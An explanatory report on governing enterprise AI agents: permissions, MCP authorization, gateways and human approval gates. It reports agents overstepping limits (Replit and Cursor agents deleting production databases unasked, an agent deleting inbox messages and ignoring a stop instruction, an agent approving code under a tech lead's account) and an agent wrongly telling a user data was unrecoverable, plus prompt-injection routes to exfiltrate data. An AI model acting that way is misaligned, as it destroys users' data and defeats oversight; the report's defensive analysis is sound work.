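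Writing directly to the database is still sometimes justified. If an agent calculates sales forecasts and stores them in its own table, there may be no application to go through. An API can also be too slow for correcting 40,000 misspelt addresses. The agent can instead make the corrections in a transaction, which the database can undo completely until someone confirms it. If the database reports 400,000 changed rows instead of the expected 40,000, an employee can cancel the whole operation.

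Larsen and Moghaddam separate reading from writing completely. Their agents read the compiled pages, but a single component makes all changes in the original systems, which remain authoritative. Companies can adopt this separation without rewriting their data as prose, by having agents read from the warehouse and sending any changes through the applications' APIs.

### Two deleted databases

In July 2025, an AI agent from Replit, a platform where people build software by describing what they want, deleted a live database while Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software community SaaStr, was testing the agent. Fortune (2025) reports that the deletion wiped out data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. A freeze was supposed to prevent any changes at the time, but evidently nothing in the software enforced it. SaaStr thought the biggest problem was that the agent had direct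 access to the live database while it was still developing the application.

The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, but he recovered it manually. Much of the press coverage focused on the agent's statement that it had "panicked", but a model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence of the cause. The lack of a barrier between test and live data better explains why the mistake did so much damage.

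Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced separate databases for development and production, better recovery and a mode in which the agent can only plan. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent can't modify the production database and reads it through a read-only copy. Changes to the structure of the development database, such as a deleted column, still reach production when the user publishes a new version. Replit flags changes that could destroy data, lets the user try them on a copy and applies them only after approval. If the user renames a column and doesn't confirm this when Replit asks, the data in it is lost, so the user still has to read the warnings.

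Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* describes the second case. On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small software company, with a single call to the company's cloud provider, Railway. Nobody had asked for a deletion. Railway's account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says the agent had decided that deleting the data was a reasonable step towards fixing an unrelated problem.

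Two controls failed. The agent's access token covered the customer's entire account, although Railway also offers tokens for a single project. And Railway's API deleted data immediately, while the same action on its website could be undone for 48 hours. The backups also seemed to have disappeared, but Railway recovered all the data. On 1 May, Railway (2026) announced that API deletions would also be reversible for 48 hours, and it has delayed the deletion of backups.

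An API is only as safe as the checks behind it. The PocketOS agent used Railway's API, which accepted any valid token and did what the caller asked. Abdelwahab recommends a newer connection for agents, with short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools. An agent can still misuse a tool it is allowed to use, so his claim that this connection makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue" is too strong. The 48-hour delay is more dependable because it works regardless of why the agent deleted the data, as long as someone notices in time. A company will notice within minutes that its production database is missing, but if an agent deletes a rarely used archive on a Friday evening, the delay could run out on Sunday before anyone notices, and the data would be permanently lost.

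## Agents that act across several systems

If one step fails, an agent that acts across several systems usually can't undo the whole task the way a database can undo a transaction, because its steps take effect in separate applications, each with its own accounts, rules and logs.

### One refund, three systems

Suppose Marta works in customer accounts at a coffee wholesaler. A café writes that it has paid the same 900-euro invoice twice, and Marta asks an agent to sort it out. The agent uses a connector for each system, a link that lets it read or act there.

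| Step | Connector | Credential | What the agent takes to the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the café's e-mail | E-mail | Marta's delegated token | Invoice number and the café's bank details |
| Find the café's record | Customer database | Marta's delegated token | Customer number |
| Look up the payments | Payment system | The agent's own account | Two payments of 900 euros |
| Refund one payment | Payment system | The agent's own account | Refund reference |
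| Record the refund | Customer database | Marta's delegated token | Confirmation |
| Reply to the café | E-mail | Marta's delegated token | Nothing |

Each system checks only its own part. The payment system can check that the agent may issue refunds, but not whether the bank details came from the customer database or from the e-mail, which a fraudster could have sent. A rule that refunds go only to the account that made the payment would prevent this fraud. Marta's refund limit also stops applying at the third step, unless the agent passes on her identity and the payment system checks it.

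The systems can also end up with conflicting records. If the customer database is down at the fifth step, the café has its refund but its customer record doesn't show it, so a colleague may issue the refund again. The payment system should block a second refund of the same payment. The agent should send its reply last, because an e-mail can't be taken back.

### The Model Context Protocol

Many connectors use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million downloads a month of MCP's software kits, four times as many as at the start of the year. Automated systems download the same package repeatedly, so this figure is not the number of users.

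*Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) describes several parties to a connection. The host is the application in which Marta types her request. It contains clients, each of which connects to one server. The server offers tools, such as "find customer" or "issue refund", and executes the calls.

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) contains the current rules for access, which build on OAuth. A typical connection starts like this:

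1. The client calls the server without a token. The server refuses and points the client to the authorization server. It should also name the scopes that the request needs.
2. The client opens a browser page where Marta approves the access. The client has to specify which MCP server it wants the token for.
3. The authorization server issues a token, which the client sends with every later request.
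4. The MCP server checks that the token is valid and intended for it.

A server must not accept tokens meant for other servers or pass them on, so someone who steals the token for Marta's e-mail server can't use it at the payment server. But the payment server needs a separate credential for the payment system behind it, and the organisation has to choose whose permissions that credential carries.

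A token's scopes can grow during a task. If the agent has permission to read customer records and then needs to change one, the server replies that the scope is insufficient. The client can then request a new token with

requested scopes = earlier scopes ∪ newly required scopes

Letting an agent keep its existing permissions when it gains new ones prevents it from losing a permission it still needs, but over a long session it can accumulate far more permissions than any single step requires. Starting each task with a fresh token limits the build-up.

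The protocol leaves many decisions to the organisation. Authorisation is optional, and servers that communicate with the client directly on the same computer get their credentials from that computer's environment instead. The organisation also decides who may have which scopes and which servers an agent can use together. Each token covers one server, so it doesn't limit how the agent uses that server's data when calling another.

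The July 2026 release of the Model Context Protocol lets a server ask for confirmation in the middle of a call (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The database company Supabase plans to request confirmation this way before a query deletes data. The answer comes back through the client, so the server relies on the client to ask a person.

### Reasonable permissions that combine badly

An agent that can read from r sources and write to w destinations can move information along up to r × w routes. Five sources and four destinations require nine permissions but create up to 20 routes, and a fifth destination adds one permission and up to five more routes. An administrator who approves the permissions one at a time may never consider any of these routes.

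The formula counts possible routes but does not measure their risk. Copying an invoice number from an e-mail into the payment system is the purpose of Marta's task, while copying a customer list into an e-mail could be a serious leak. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) gives the example of an agent that is allowed to read confidential documents and send messages outside the company. Ordinary access control approves both actions because it checks each request separately.

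Actions can also be harmful in combination. Suppose an agent is allowed to create suppliers in the purchasing application and approve payments in the payment system. Each application enforces segregation of duties among its own users, but neither detects that the same agent has done both jobs under two account names.

An agent is especially dangerous when it can read private data, read untrusted content and send data out. An outsider can use the untrusted content to instruct the agent to find private data and send it to them. Removing the agent's access to private data leaves little to steal, and an outsider has no easy way to instruct an agent that reads only trusted content. Blocking the outgoing channel keeps the data inside, although the agent could still damage records.

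One e-mail connector can provide all three, since a mailbox contains private messages, anyone can write to it, and the agent can send from it. Removing the permission to send e-mail may not be enough. In one of Tallam's examples, data leaves through a meeting invitation, which a rule about e-mail doesn't cover. For Marta's task, the company could let the agent reply only to the address in the customer database, so that a hidden instruction couldn't redirect the reply to someone else.

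### The Salesloft Drift thefts

A connector can also be dangerous even when the agent makes no mistake. Customers of the sales software company Salesloft could connect its AI chat agent, Drift, to Salesforce and other systems. Between 8 and 18 August 2025, attackers used stolen Drift access tokens to export large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce systems (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, 2025). Google's threat researchers knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations (The Hacker News, *Salesloft OAuth Breach via Drift AI*, 2025).

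The protection of the tokens failed, and anyone who held one could use Drift's access. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens on 20 August, twelve days after the first known theft. Larsen and colleagues found no weakness in Salesforce's core platform.

They also do not describe Drift's language model playing any part. The attackers ran their own queries, and an integration without any AI would have exposed the same data if it held the same tokens. The incident is therefore good evidence about the risks of connectors, but almost none about how agents behave.

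The attackers searched the stolen data for passwords and access keys to other systems, including Amazon's cloud and Snowflake. A password pasted into a support case could therefore give them access to another system. They also used Drift's e-mail connection to read messages in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. On 28 August, Google advised all Drift customers to treat every token connected to the product as potentially compromised. A company that gives one supplier access to several systems should know in advance how to revoke that access in each of them.

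### Outside agents in Salesforce

Headless 360 lets agents built by other companies use Salesforce through more than 60 MCP and command-line tools. In *Salesforce Expands Headless 360 to Enable Agentic CX*, Roche (2026) reports that an August 2026 expansion lets agents discover and use a company's existing functions.

According to Salesforce's *Headless Doesn't Mean Ungoverned*, outside agents use delegated authority and can't run under a shared service account. If an administrator revokes the user's token, the agent can no longer act for that user.

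In a traditional integration, the API limits what the other program can do. An outside agent can read, create, change or delete any record that its user can, and the company may not know which model the agent runs on. Salesforce advises administrators to start from a list of the agent's tasks when deciding what it can access. An agent that identifies customers and reads their case history needs accounts, contacts and parts of the cases, but not billing data.

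This advice is hard to follow when the agent runs as an employee who needs billing data. Any field the administrator hides from the agent is also hidden from the employee. The token doesn't solve the problem, because its MCP scope covers access to the servers in general. The company could give the employee a second, narrower user account for the agent. Alternatively, it could connect the agent only to Salesforce's read-only server, which would stop the agent from changing records but still let it read the billing data.

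Because these agents bypass the user interface, Salesforce advises companies to move any rules enforced only there into checks that run whenever a record changes. Companies should also test what happens when an agent calls the tools twice or in an unusual order. Salesforce explains its model with examples but gives no measurements of how well it works.

### Gateways and registries

Salesforce can check whether an agent may read a customer's record, but it can't control what happens to the agent's copy afterwards. A gateway, which is software that sits between the agents and the applications, can check more of the data's path between systems because it can inspect, change or block traffic in both directions.

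MuleSoft, Salesforce's integration company, gives an example in which an employee asks an agent whether a customer called Acme is at risk of leaving. A gateway confirms that the employee's team may use the read-only Salesforce server, and flags an e-mail address in the response for removal. It then blocks phone numbers in the next response, which comes from Salesforce's combined customer data. Before the agent queries Snowflake for industry comparisons, the gateway checks that the agent hasn't made too many requests.

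The new version of MCP makes some of these checks easier. Each web request now includes the tool's name in its header, so a gateway can block a call to a tool without reading the body of the message. This is enough to keep a marketing agent from using tools that change records. To enforce a 200-euro limit on refunds, the gateway must also read the body, because the amount is there.

A registry lists the approved agents or the servers they may use, but it prevents unapproved use only if access depends on it. SAP's MCP gateway ties access to registration (SAP, 2026). A developer registers an agent and subscribes to a server, and the agent then gets a credential with a limited scope.

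Forrester's *Enterprise Architects Must Choose* argues for central checks on every tool call, whichever vendor built the agent. If the limits are built into each agent, a policy change requires updating all of them. This is a good argument for a company with agents from five suppliers, but a company with one agent in one application may not need a separate layer of checks.

MuleSoft exaggerates what its gateway adds. In one article, it warns that calls from outside agents reach Salesforce under a generic account, but it also explains that all four Salesforce servers covered there require each user to sign in. One of the gateway's safeguards adds instructions such as "Do not retrieve employee salary data" to the prompt, which is no substitute for a permission that hides the salaries.

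A gateway also can't check traffic that goes around it. If a developer gives an agent a direct token for the payment system, the agent can issue refunds without going through the gateway. If the gateway stores the tokens for every connected system, it becomes as attractive a target as Drift was.

### One decision for each action

A gateway that checks each call separately would still let an agent read a confidential contract and then e-mail it to an outsider. Tallam's five-plane architecture, published in June 2026, is designed to prevent this. Its "reasoning plane" makes one decision about each action, based on the agent's plan, its earlier actions in the session and the chain of people and agents it is working for. The other four planes, which are a company's existing network, identity, endpoint and data systems, carry out the decision.

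The firewall, the sign-in system and the data controls usually evaluate each action separately, using partial information, so all of them can approve an action that violates the company's overall policy.

Besides allowing or refusing an action, the reasoning plane can pause it, ask a person, narrow the agent's permissions, change the request, postpone it until a condition is met, or reverse something the agent has already done. When Tallam replayed the case of a confidential document and an outside message, the system narrowed the agent's permissions after the agent had read the document.

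Such a rule can also be selective. Suppose three of the five sources above hold confidential data and two of the four destinations are outside the company. A ban on sending confidential data outside closes 3 × 2 = 6 routes and leaves the other 14 open, so the agent can still do most of its work.

The evidence for the architecture is limited. Tallam built only the core of the decision system and simulated the agent and the other four planes. The core calculated the correct permissions for all 5,000 randomly generated chains of delegation and rejected every attempt to pass on authority that the sender didn't have. Decisions took about 5 to 15 microseconds on average, while an agent's action typically takes at least a tenth of a second. The tests show that the code follows the design and is fast enough, but they don't measure how many attacks it would stop in a real company.

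One of the underlying ideas has better evidence. Tallam cites CaMeL, an earlier design that separates the user's request from untrusted data, so that hidden instructions in the data can't redirect the agent. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for agent security, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Losing seven percentage points is reasonable for an agent that handles payments, though perhaps not for one that books meeting rooms.

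A company building the full system would face several obstacles. The most useful moment to intervene is when the agent forms its plan, but few agent products let other software see the plan. Most allow a check only when the agent calls a tool. No existing policy language can express all the rules the design requires. The architecture also can't improve the agent's judgement, so it would permit a refund to the wrong café if the agent had authority to refund both cafés. Some mistakes can't be reversed, so Tallam suggests delaying irreversible actions until the agent has finished the checks it can still undo.

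### Agents that operate the screen

Some agents use an application's screen as a person would, so they need no connector. The Fashion Law's *Can Companies Use Anti-Hacking Laws to Stop AI Shopping Agents?* (2026) describes how the assistant in Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity, finds a product on Amazon. The assistant takes screenshots, sends them from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, and gets back instructions for the next step.

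An agent that works in a session the user has already opened doesn't have to enter a password or a second proof of identity, and it can reach whatever the user can. This is convenient for an old personnel system without an API. The system's business rules still apply, which they would not if the agent had direct access to the database. But the model may click past warnings on the form, and the log is likely to record the agent's actions under the employee's name alone.

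An MCP gateway doesn't capture the agent's clicks in a browser. If the browser is also signed in to the employee's e-mail, the agent may have private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out in the same window. A separate browser profile, signed in only to the personnel system, would reduce the risk considerably. A separate user account for the agent would also distinguish its actions from the employee's in the log.

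The application may be unable to tell such an agent from a person. Amazon's terms require AI agents to identify themselves and stay on the public parts of its site. According to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026), Amazon alleged that Comet's agent entered customers' accounts without identifying itself, and that its activity looked like a human user's. On 9 March 2026, a federal judge in California temporarily barred the agent from those accounts, finding that Amazon was likely to win under federal and state anti-hacking laws.

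An appeals court lifted the ban on 4 August. The judges held that the user, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon's computers when the user gives the agent a task there, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). This was the first federal appeals court to consider the question (WSGR Data Advisor, *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision*, 2026). The digital rights group EFF had argued for the same reading because users operate the tool. Perplexity says the dispute is about users' right to choose their own AI, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

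The court's reasoning fits a shopper who asks an agent for help with their own account. It gives a company less guidance about its employees' agents, because the ruling came early in the case, concerned anti-hacking laws, and did not settle what a business software contract may forbid.

### What vendors allow and charge

Vendors of business software have started to set terms for outside agents. SAP's *API Policy*, published in April 2026, is the strictest prominent example. It prohibits using SAP's APIs with AI systems that "plan, select, or execute sequences of API calls", except through routes SAP endorses. ASUG, a user group for SAP customers, lists three: handing work to SAP's own Joule agents, using SAP's MCP gateway, and extracting data through SAP's Business Data Cloud.

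Other vendors charge for access or limit it. PYMNTS's *ServiceNow, SAP and Workday Make AI Agents Pay to Play* (2026) reports that ServiceNow will charge for each operation an outside agent completes through a new layer called Action Fabric. A JPMorgan analyst described the charge as effectively a tax on customers who use outside agents with data they already store in ServiceNow. Workday's chief executive also sees considerable financial upside in charging for agents' access. Datadog, which makes monitoring software, limits customers to 5,000 requests a day and 50,000 a month on its MCP server, with some exceptions, so a customer that used the full daily allowance would reach the monthly limit in ten days.

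SAP restricts outside AI agents more than Salesforce and ServiceNow do, but the difference is smaller than Techzine's *SAP blocks external AI agents, Salesforce and ServiceNow don’t* suggests. The article describes the other two as offering "complete openness", but ServiceNow meters outside agents' access, and Redress Compliance, a consultancy that helps companies negotiate software contracts, says Salesforce sets several prices for Headless 360 deal by deal, including the unit it charges for MCP tool calls. SAP allows any outside AI platform that uses an endorsed route.

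SAP defends its policy on security and stability grounds. It says automated AI traffic is growing several times faster than human activity, and that unapproved agents can get around its customers' security controls. Its chief executive, Christian Klein, argues that SAP has to slow down an API that receives millions of calls, according to ERP Today's *SAP API Policy Raises New Questions About ERP Integration and AI Access*.

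An ordinary script can overload an API as easily as an agent can, so concern about load justifies a limit on requests but not a special rule for AI. Security is a stronger reason for such a rule, because an agent may call operations in an order that nobody has tested, and a registered route lets an administrator cut off one agent without blocking the rest. But the route doesn't have to belong to a company that also sells competing agents.

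The critics focus on that conflict of interest. CISPE, an association of European cloud providers, argues that the policy could lock in customers and may breach the EU's Data Act, under which security is not a blanket excuse for refusing to let systems work together. CISPE's members have a commercial interest in easier access to SAP's data. Forrester's *SAP Is Attempting To Become The Gatekeeper Of Enterprise AI* (2026) urges IT chiefs to push back and warns that prices may jump in 2027. DSAG, another SAP user group, wants the policy to spell out SAP's promised fair-use model.

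SAP replies that it won't charge customers for access to their own data and will talk to a customer before restricting an existing integration. The enforcement that began on 9 June 2026 concerned an older interface for extracting data in bulk, and customers can postpone the change until the end of the year. *SAP beefs up Business AI Platform and Joule* (Tredger, 2026) reports that in October SAP's technology chief, Philipp Herzig, said its agent gateway gave outside agents "full interoperability". A customer can test that claim by giving Joule and an outside agent the same ten tasks and comparing what each can do and what it costs.

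These terms also affect oversight. If the vendor charges for each operation, it costs more to have the agent check the café's record again just before issuing the refund. If the approved connector is too expensive or too limited, employees may use a browser agent instead, which avoids both the charge and the gateway's checks.

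## Human approval and who gives it

A gateway can stop a payment that breaks a rule, but a person has to notice the many wrong payments that don't. An approval gate holds an action until a person or a fixed policy clears it. People can also oversee an agent by interrupting it while it works or reviewing what it has done.

### Before, during and after

Suppose 40 cafés have paid the coffee wholesaler twice, and Marta asks her agent to refund them all. If she has to approve the refunds first, she can catch a wrong one before the money is sent, but the cafés wait until she has time. If she can only interrupt the agent, it starts at once, and she can stop it when she sees a refund of 9,000 euros instead of 900. But she has to be watching, and an agent that issues 40 refunds in two seconds will finish before she can react. If she reviews the refunds the next morning, she may have to ask a café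 to send money back.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend providing for all three. In practice, people seem to rely less on approval as they get used to an agent. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) examined how people used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in late 2025 and early 2026. New users let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users.

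Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users still monitor the agent but step in only when necessary. That is plausible, but the figures don't show how many harmful actions these users stopped. In about a third of interruptions, users supplied missing information or corrections, and in 17% they stepped in because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

Reviewing an agent's work afterwards is hard if the reviewer has to read everything the agent did. Participants in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) missed errors and felt overwhelmed by long lists of actions. A redesigned display made them more confident, especially in their wrong judgments. Marta would probably do better to compare each refund with the duplicate payment than to read the agent's whole log.

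### Which actions to hold

The six agencies advise organisations to classify an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. A simple calculation can combine them. For one type of action, p is the chance that the agent gets it wrong, L is the loss if it does, r is the share of that loss the company can recover, and c is the chance that the approver notices the error. Approval is worth the cost k of the approver's time if

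p × L × (1 − r) × c > k

For example, suppose an agent gets 2% of its 80-euro refunds wrong, the company recovers half the money, and an approver notices 60% of the errors. Approval then saves an average of 0.02 × 80 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.48 euros per refund. If the approver costs 36 euros an hour and spends 30 seconds on each refund, approval costs 0.30 euros, leaving a gain of only 0.18 euros, which the delay to customers could outweigh. With the same invented rates, approving a 9,000-euro payment saves an average of 54 euros. Making an action easier to undo, as Railway did with its 48-hour delay on deletions, can also be cheaper than paying someone to approve it.

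The calculation works poorly for harm that is very rare or hard to price, such as a leak of medical records. The agencies therefore want a person to approve every high-impact action and recommend quarantining any request to delete logs until someone reviews it.

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a sequence of checks in which one set of rules first blocks forbidden actions, another then allows low-risk ones, and a person decides the rest. Because the blocking rules come first, a rule that carelessly allows a forbidden action can't override them.

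The agencies require the system's designers or operators, not the agent, to decide when approval is needed. An agent that misreads a 9,000-euro invoice as 900 euros would also classify the payment as too small to need approval, so nobody would be asked to review it. Hidden text in an invoice could also cause the agent to treat it as already approved by a manager.

Telling an agent to ask first is not enough. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who instructed an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to.

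An agent can usefully ask for help even when it isn't required to. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. A sensible rule is that an agent may add stops for human input but may not remove any.

### A trade that the model could not clear

The trading assistant in *A Reference Architecture for Integrating Agentic AI into Enterprise Software*, published in October 2026, keeps this decision away from the model. A portfolio manager can ask the assistant about a fund's carbon emissions or submit a trade. A trade goes through these steps:

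1. The access system establishes who the manager is and what the manager's role permits.
2. The language model chooses the next step, such as looking up a company's emissions or submitting the trade. It can request a step but can't carry it out.
3. Ordinary code collects the holdings and emissions figures from earlier results. The model never supplies them.
4. A separate compliance service, which holds the fund's rules, checks the trade on submission and clears it if it complies.
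5. If the trade breaks a rule and the manager requests an override, the service holds it. Someone else with the right to approve overrides has to release it.

The rules limit the size of any one holding, the exposure to companies with high emissions, and the carbon intensity of the whole portfolio:

portfolio intensity = sum of (holding's share of the portfolio × its emissions ÷ its revenue)

In one question, a portfolio held four chip makers. STMicroelectronics made up 30% and emitted 45.47 tonnes per million dollars of revenue. Infineon and Micron made up 25% each, with 28.99 and 439.94 tonnes. The data had no revenue figure for TSMC, the remaining 20%, so the code calculated the intensity of the other 80%:

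(0.30 × 45.47 + 0.25 × 28.99 + 0.25 × 439.94) ÷ 0.80 = 163.59

The assistant said in its answer that one company was missing from the figure. An approver deciding on an override would also need to know about such a gap, because including the missing company could raise or lower the figure.

Yu and colleagues put seven questions to the assistant, three times each, including two that involved trades. The service cleared the compliant trade in every run and held the one that breached two limits. The researchers then tested who could release a held trade. The service refused the portfolio manager, who had no right to approve overrides, and a submitter who did have that right. It accepted the compliance officer. This applies segregation of duties to an agent's work, since even a person with the authority to approve trades can't approve their own.

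The system is a research prototype with invented fund rules and a single model. No trading system was connected, so a cleared trade was only an entry in a record. Yu and colleagues designed the tests around their own architecture, and they say the results show that its boundaries can be enforced, not that they are better than others. The tests didn't cover the compliance officer's judgement, so an officer who approved every override without reading it would have produced the same results. The service would also clear a trade in the wrong company's shares if the trade stayed within the limits.

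### The approver's working day

The number of actions a company holds determines how much time its approvers need:

hours of approval = actions × share held × seconds per decision ÷ 3,600

If an agent takes 2,000 actions a day and a person spends 30 seconds approving each one, approval takes 16.7 hours a day, which is full-time work for at least two people. Requiring approval for only 3% of the actions reduces this to 30 minutes but leaves 1,940 actions a day that nobody approves.

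Thirty seconds is a realistic figure for how long a person takes to decide on an agent's request. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) timed people who approved or denied such requests. The median decision took 16 seconds with a bare prompt and 39 seconds with a full record of the agent's earlier steps.

The value of those 30 minutes depends on which 60 actions the gate holds. Suppose 20 of the 2,000 are wrong. A random selection of 60 would include, on average, fewer than one of them. If good rules send 16 of the 20 to the gate and the approver catches three quarters of those, 12 are stopped. The other eight still go through, including four that the rules never sent to the approver.

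The company could also review a random sample of 60 of the 1,940 other actions the next day. Only four of the 1,940 are wrong, so the reviewer would find one about every eight days. This would prevent very little harm directly, but it could show that the rules let the wrong kind of action through.

### How approval becomes a habit

People who see many harmless requests may start approving them without reading, which researchers call approval fatigue. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93% of its permission prompts. The later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. Neither figure proves that users were careless, since most of the requests were probably safe. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented. This may mean they pay more attention to a plan than to a single command, but they can also reject a plan because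 they prefer another approach.

Anthropic also tested directly whether people pay attention to approval prompts. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company and, in each session, replaced one prompt with a request to approve a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. They refused about 17% of these commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than an employee would.

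Weaker evidence from ordinary work supports the same conclusion. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. Between their earlier and later reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the share of reviews that requested changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Improvements in the agents' code could explain part of this shift.

Some users avoid approval prompts altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports about agents and files. In 80 of the 105, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompt showed a command without explaining its effect. Some reports fell into both groups.

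Anthropic's answer is to have another model check most actions. This checker receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, because a persuasive explanation could lead to a wrong decision. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the test with the hired testers, though Anthropic was making the case for its own product. In an earlier evaluation, the checker missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

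### From code to invoices

Coding differs from business work in ways that affect approval. A programmer can usually restore an earlier version of a file, but a company can't always recover a payment. A programmer may also see dozens of technical commands in an hour, while a finance manager might approve 20 invoices a day and know most of the suppliers. Anthropic warns that its findings on Claude Code may not apply to other products.

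Two studies come closer to office work. Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers judge requests involving e-mail, documents and purchasing. In one case, a user wanted to give an auditor only the totals from some supplier invoices, but hidden instructions led the agent to copy the full invoice lines into the file. The final request, to send the file to an approved recipient, looked harmless.

| What the approver saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved |
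|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% |
| Also the user's original limits and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% |

Participants who had more information clearly gave fewer unsafe approvals. The number fell further when the same facts were reorganised, but that drop could be due to chance, since each version had only 20 participants.

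Yan tested 113 people who don't work in software. They supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who decided on every action approved 40.3% of those seven. Another group first wrote their own rules, such as never spending money or always asking first, and blocked even fewer of the unrequested actions. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and approved two thirds of the unrequested actions that came up. A company should therefore be wary of letting each employee write the rules for an approval gate.

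These approval rates are lower than the 86% in Anthropic's test, but that doesn't mean office workers are more careful, because half of the requests in Hossain and colleagues' study were unsafe, compared with one per session in Anthropic's. Real approvers rarely see unsafe requests, so habit may affect them more than it affected the volunteers. None of these studies followed employees who approve an agent's payments as part of their job, so the exact percentages shouldn't be applied to them, though they probably also risk approving requests out of habit.

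Effort is not a reliable sign of good oversight. The 36 participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) ran tests and inspected results, but often didn't produce the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about as confident when they missed the defects as when they found them.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) argues that when approvers grant every request as a matter of routine, the agent is in effect more autonomous than the company's policy says. It recommends measuring how long approvers take and how often they edit or reject a request. It also recommends testing approvers with planted errors, as a manager can do with drafts.

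### Whose approval it is

Sometimes the approver is an agent. A fintech startup required someone other than the author to approve each change to its main code. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026) reports that for 71 of the 263 changes merged under this rule, the only approval came from an agent using the tech lead's account. The approval gate checked which account approved the change, but not who was using the account. For important actions, the gate should require something the agent can't supply, such as a fingerprint or a code on the approver's phone.

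Even a real approval may rest on an agent's reading or depend on a later fix. One engineer in *Who Approved This?* (2026), a study of approvals at a fintech startup, left the line-by-line reading to agents and then checked their findings, which caught a test that had passed by luck. But a person who checks only what an agent found may miss what the agent missed. The engineer also approved two changes on condition that someone fixed a problem later, and the gate treated these as ordinary approvals. If a finance manager will approve an invoice only once it is corrected, the gate should hold the payment until someone makes the correction.

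### Agents that check one another

A company with many agents might save its approvers' time by having the agents check each other's work. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, compared how teams of agents and single agents behave. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. It couldn't meet both targets, so the agents had to choose a balance between them.

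A team of AI agents, with one manager and eight programmers, often made worse choices than one agent working alone. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's program. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 but about one point with Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, building a news recommender meant to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points. A company therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent, or even from the same team's results on another task.

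The agents in each team tended to stick to their own parts. The teams tested the finished program less often, found harm less often and were less likely to fix what they found. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap in the sepsis task, but the link was weaker for the news recommender.

Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when their instructions emphasised safety, and neither did a group chat. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements for the whole system and to make one agent the safety lead, with the authority to change any part of the program. In the sepsis task, this brought the teams back to the level of a single agent.

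These results cast doubt on the six agencies' recommendation that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, with a person also approving when the stakes are high. If each agent assumes that another has checked a supplier's bank details, three approvals may catch no more errors than one. Srinivasan and colleagues used only Claude models and didn't test payments, so the size of the effect in a finance department is unknown. But giving one agent responsibility for the final result takes little effort. People can also each leave a check to someone else, so a gate should send each request to one named person, with a deputy for absences.

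### Where the gate can go

Every placement has a point at which software can hold an action, but each of these gates has a weakness:

| Placement | Possible gate | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Adjacent assistant | The user's Send button, or a prompt before the assistant acts | Edits that take effect before anyone reads them |
| Workflow-bound agent | A step between the agent's choice and the procedure that carries it out | Many small actions that each stay below the limit |
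| Data-layer agent | A separate table of proposed changes that a person releases | Changes made through another account with write permission |
| Cross-system agent | A check in the receiving system, or a gateway in front of it | In the receiving system, a harmful combination of steps; at a gateway, traffic that goes around it |

Human approval is easiest to add in a workflow because business processes already wait for people, such as a manager who must approve an expense claim. A database, by contrast, normally carries out any permitted command at once. An agent correcting 40,000 addresses could leave its transaction open until someone approves it, but a long wait can prevent other people from changing the same records. It can instead write the corrections to a separate table, where an employee checks a sample before releasing them.

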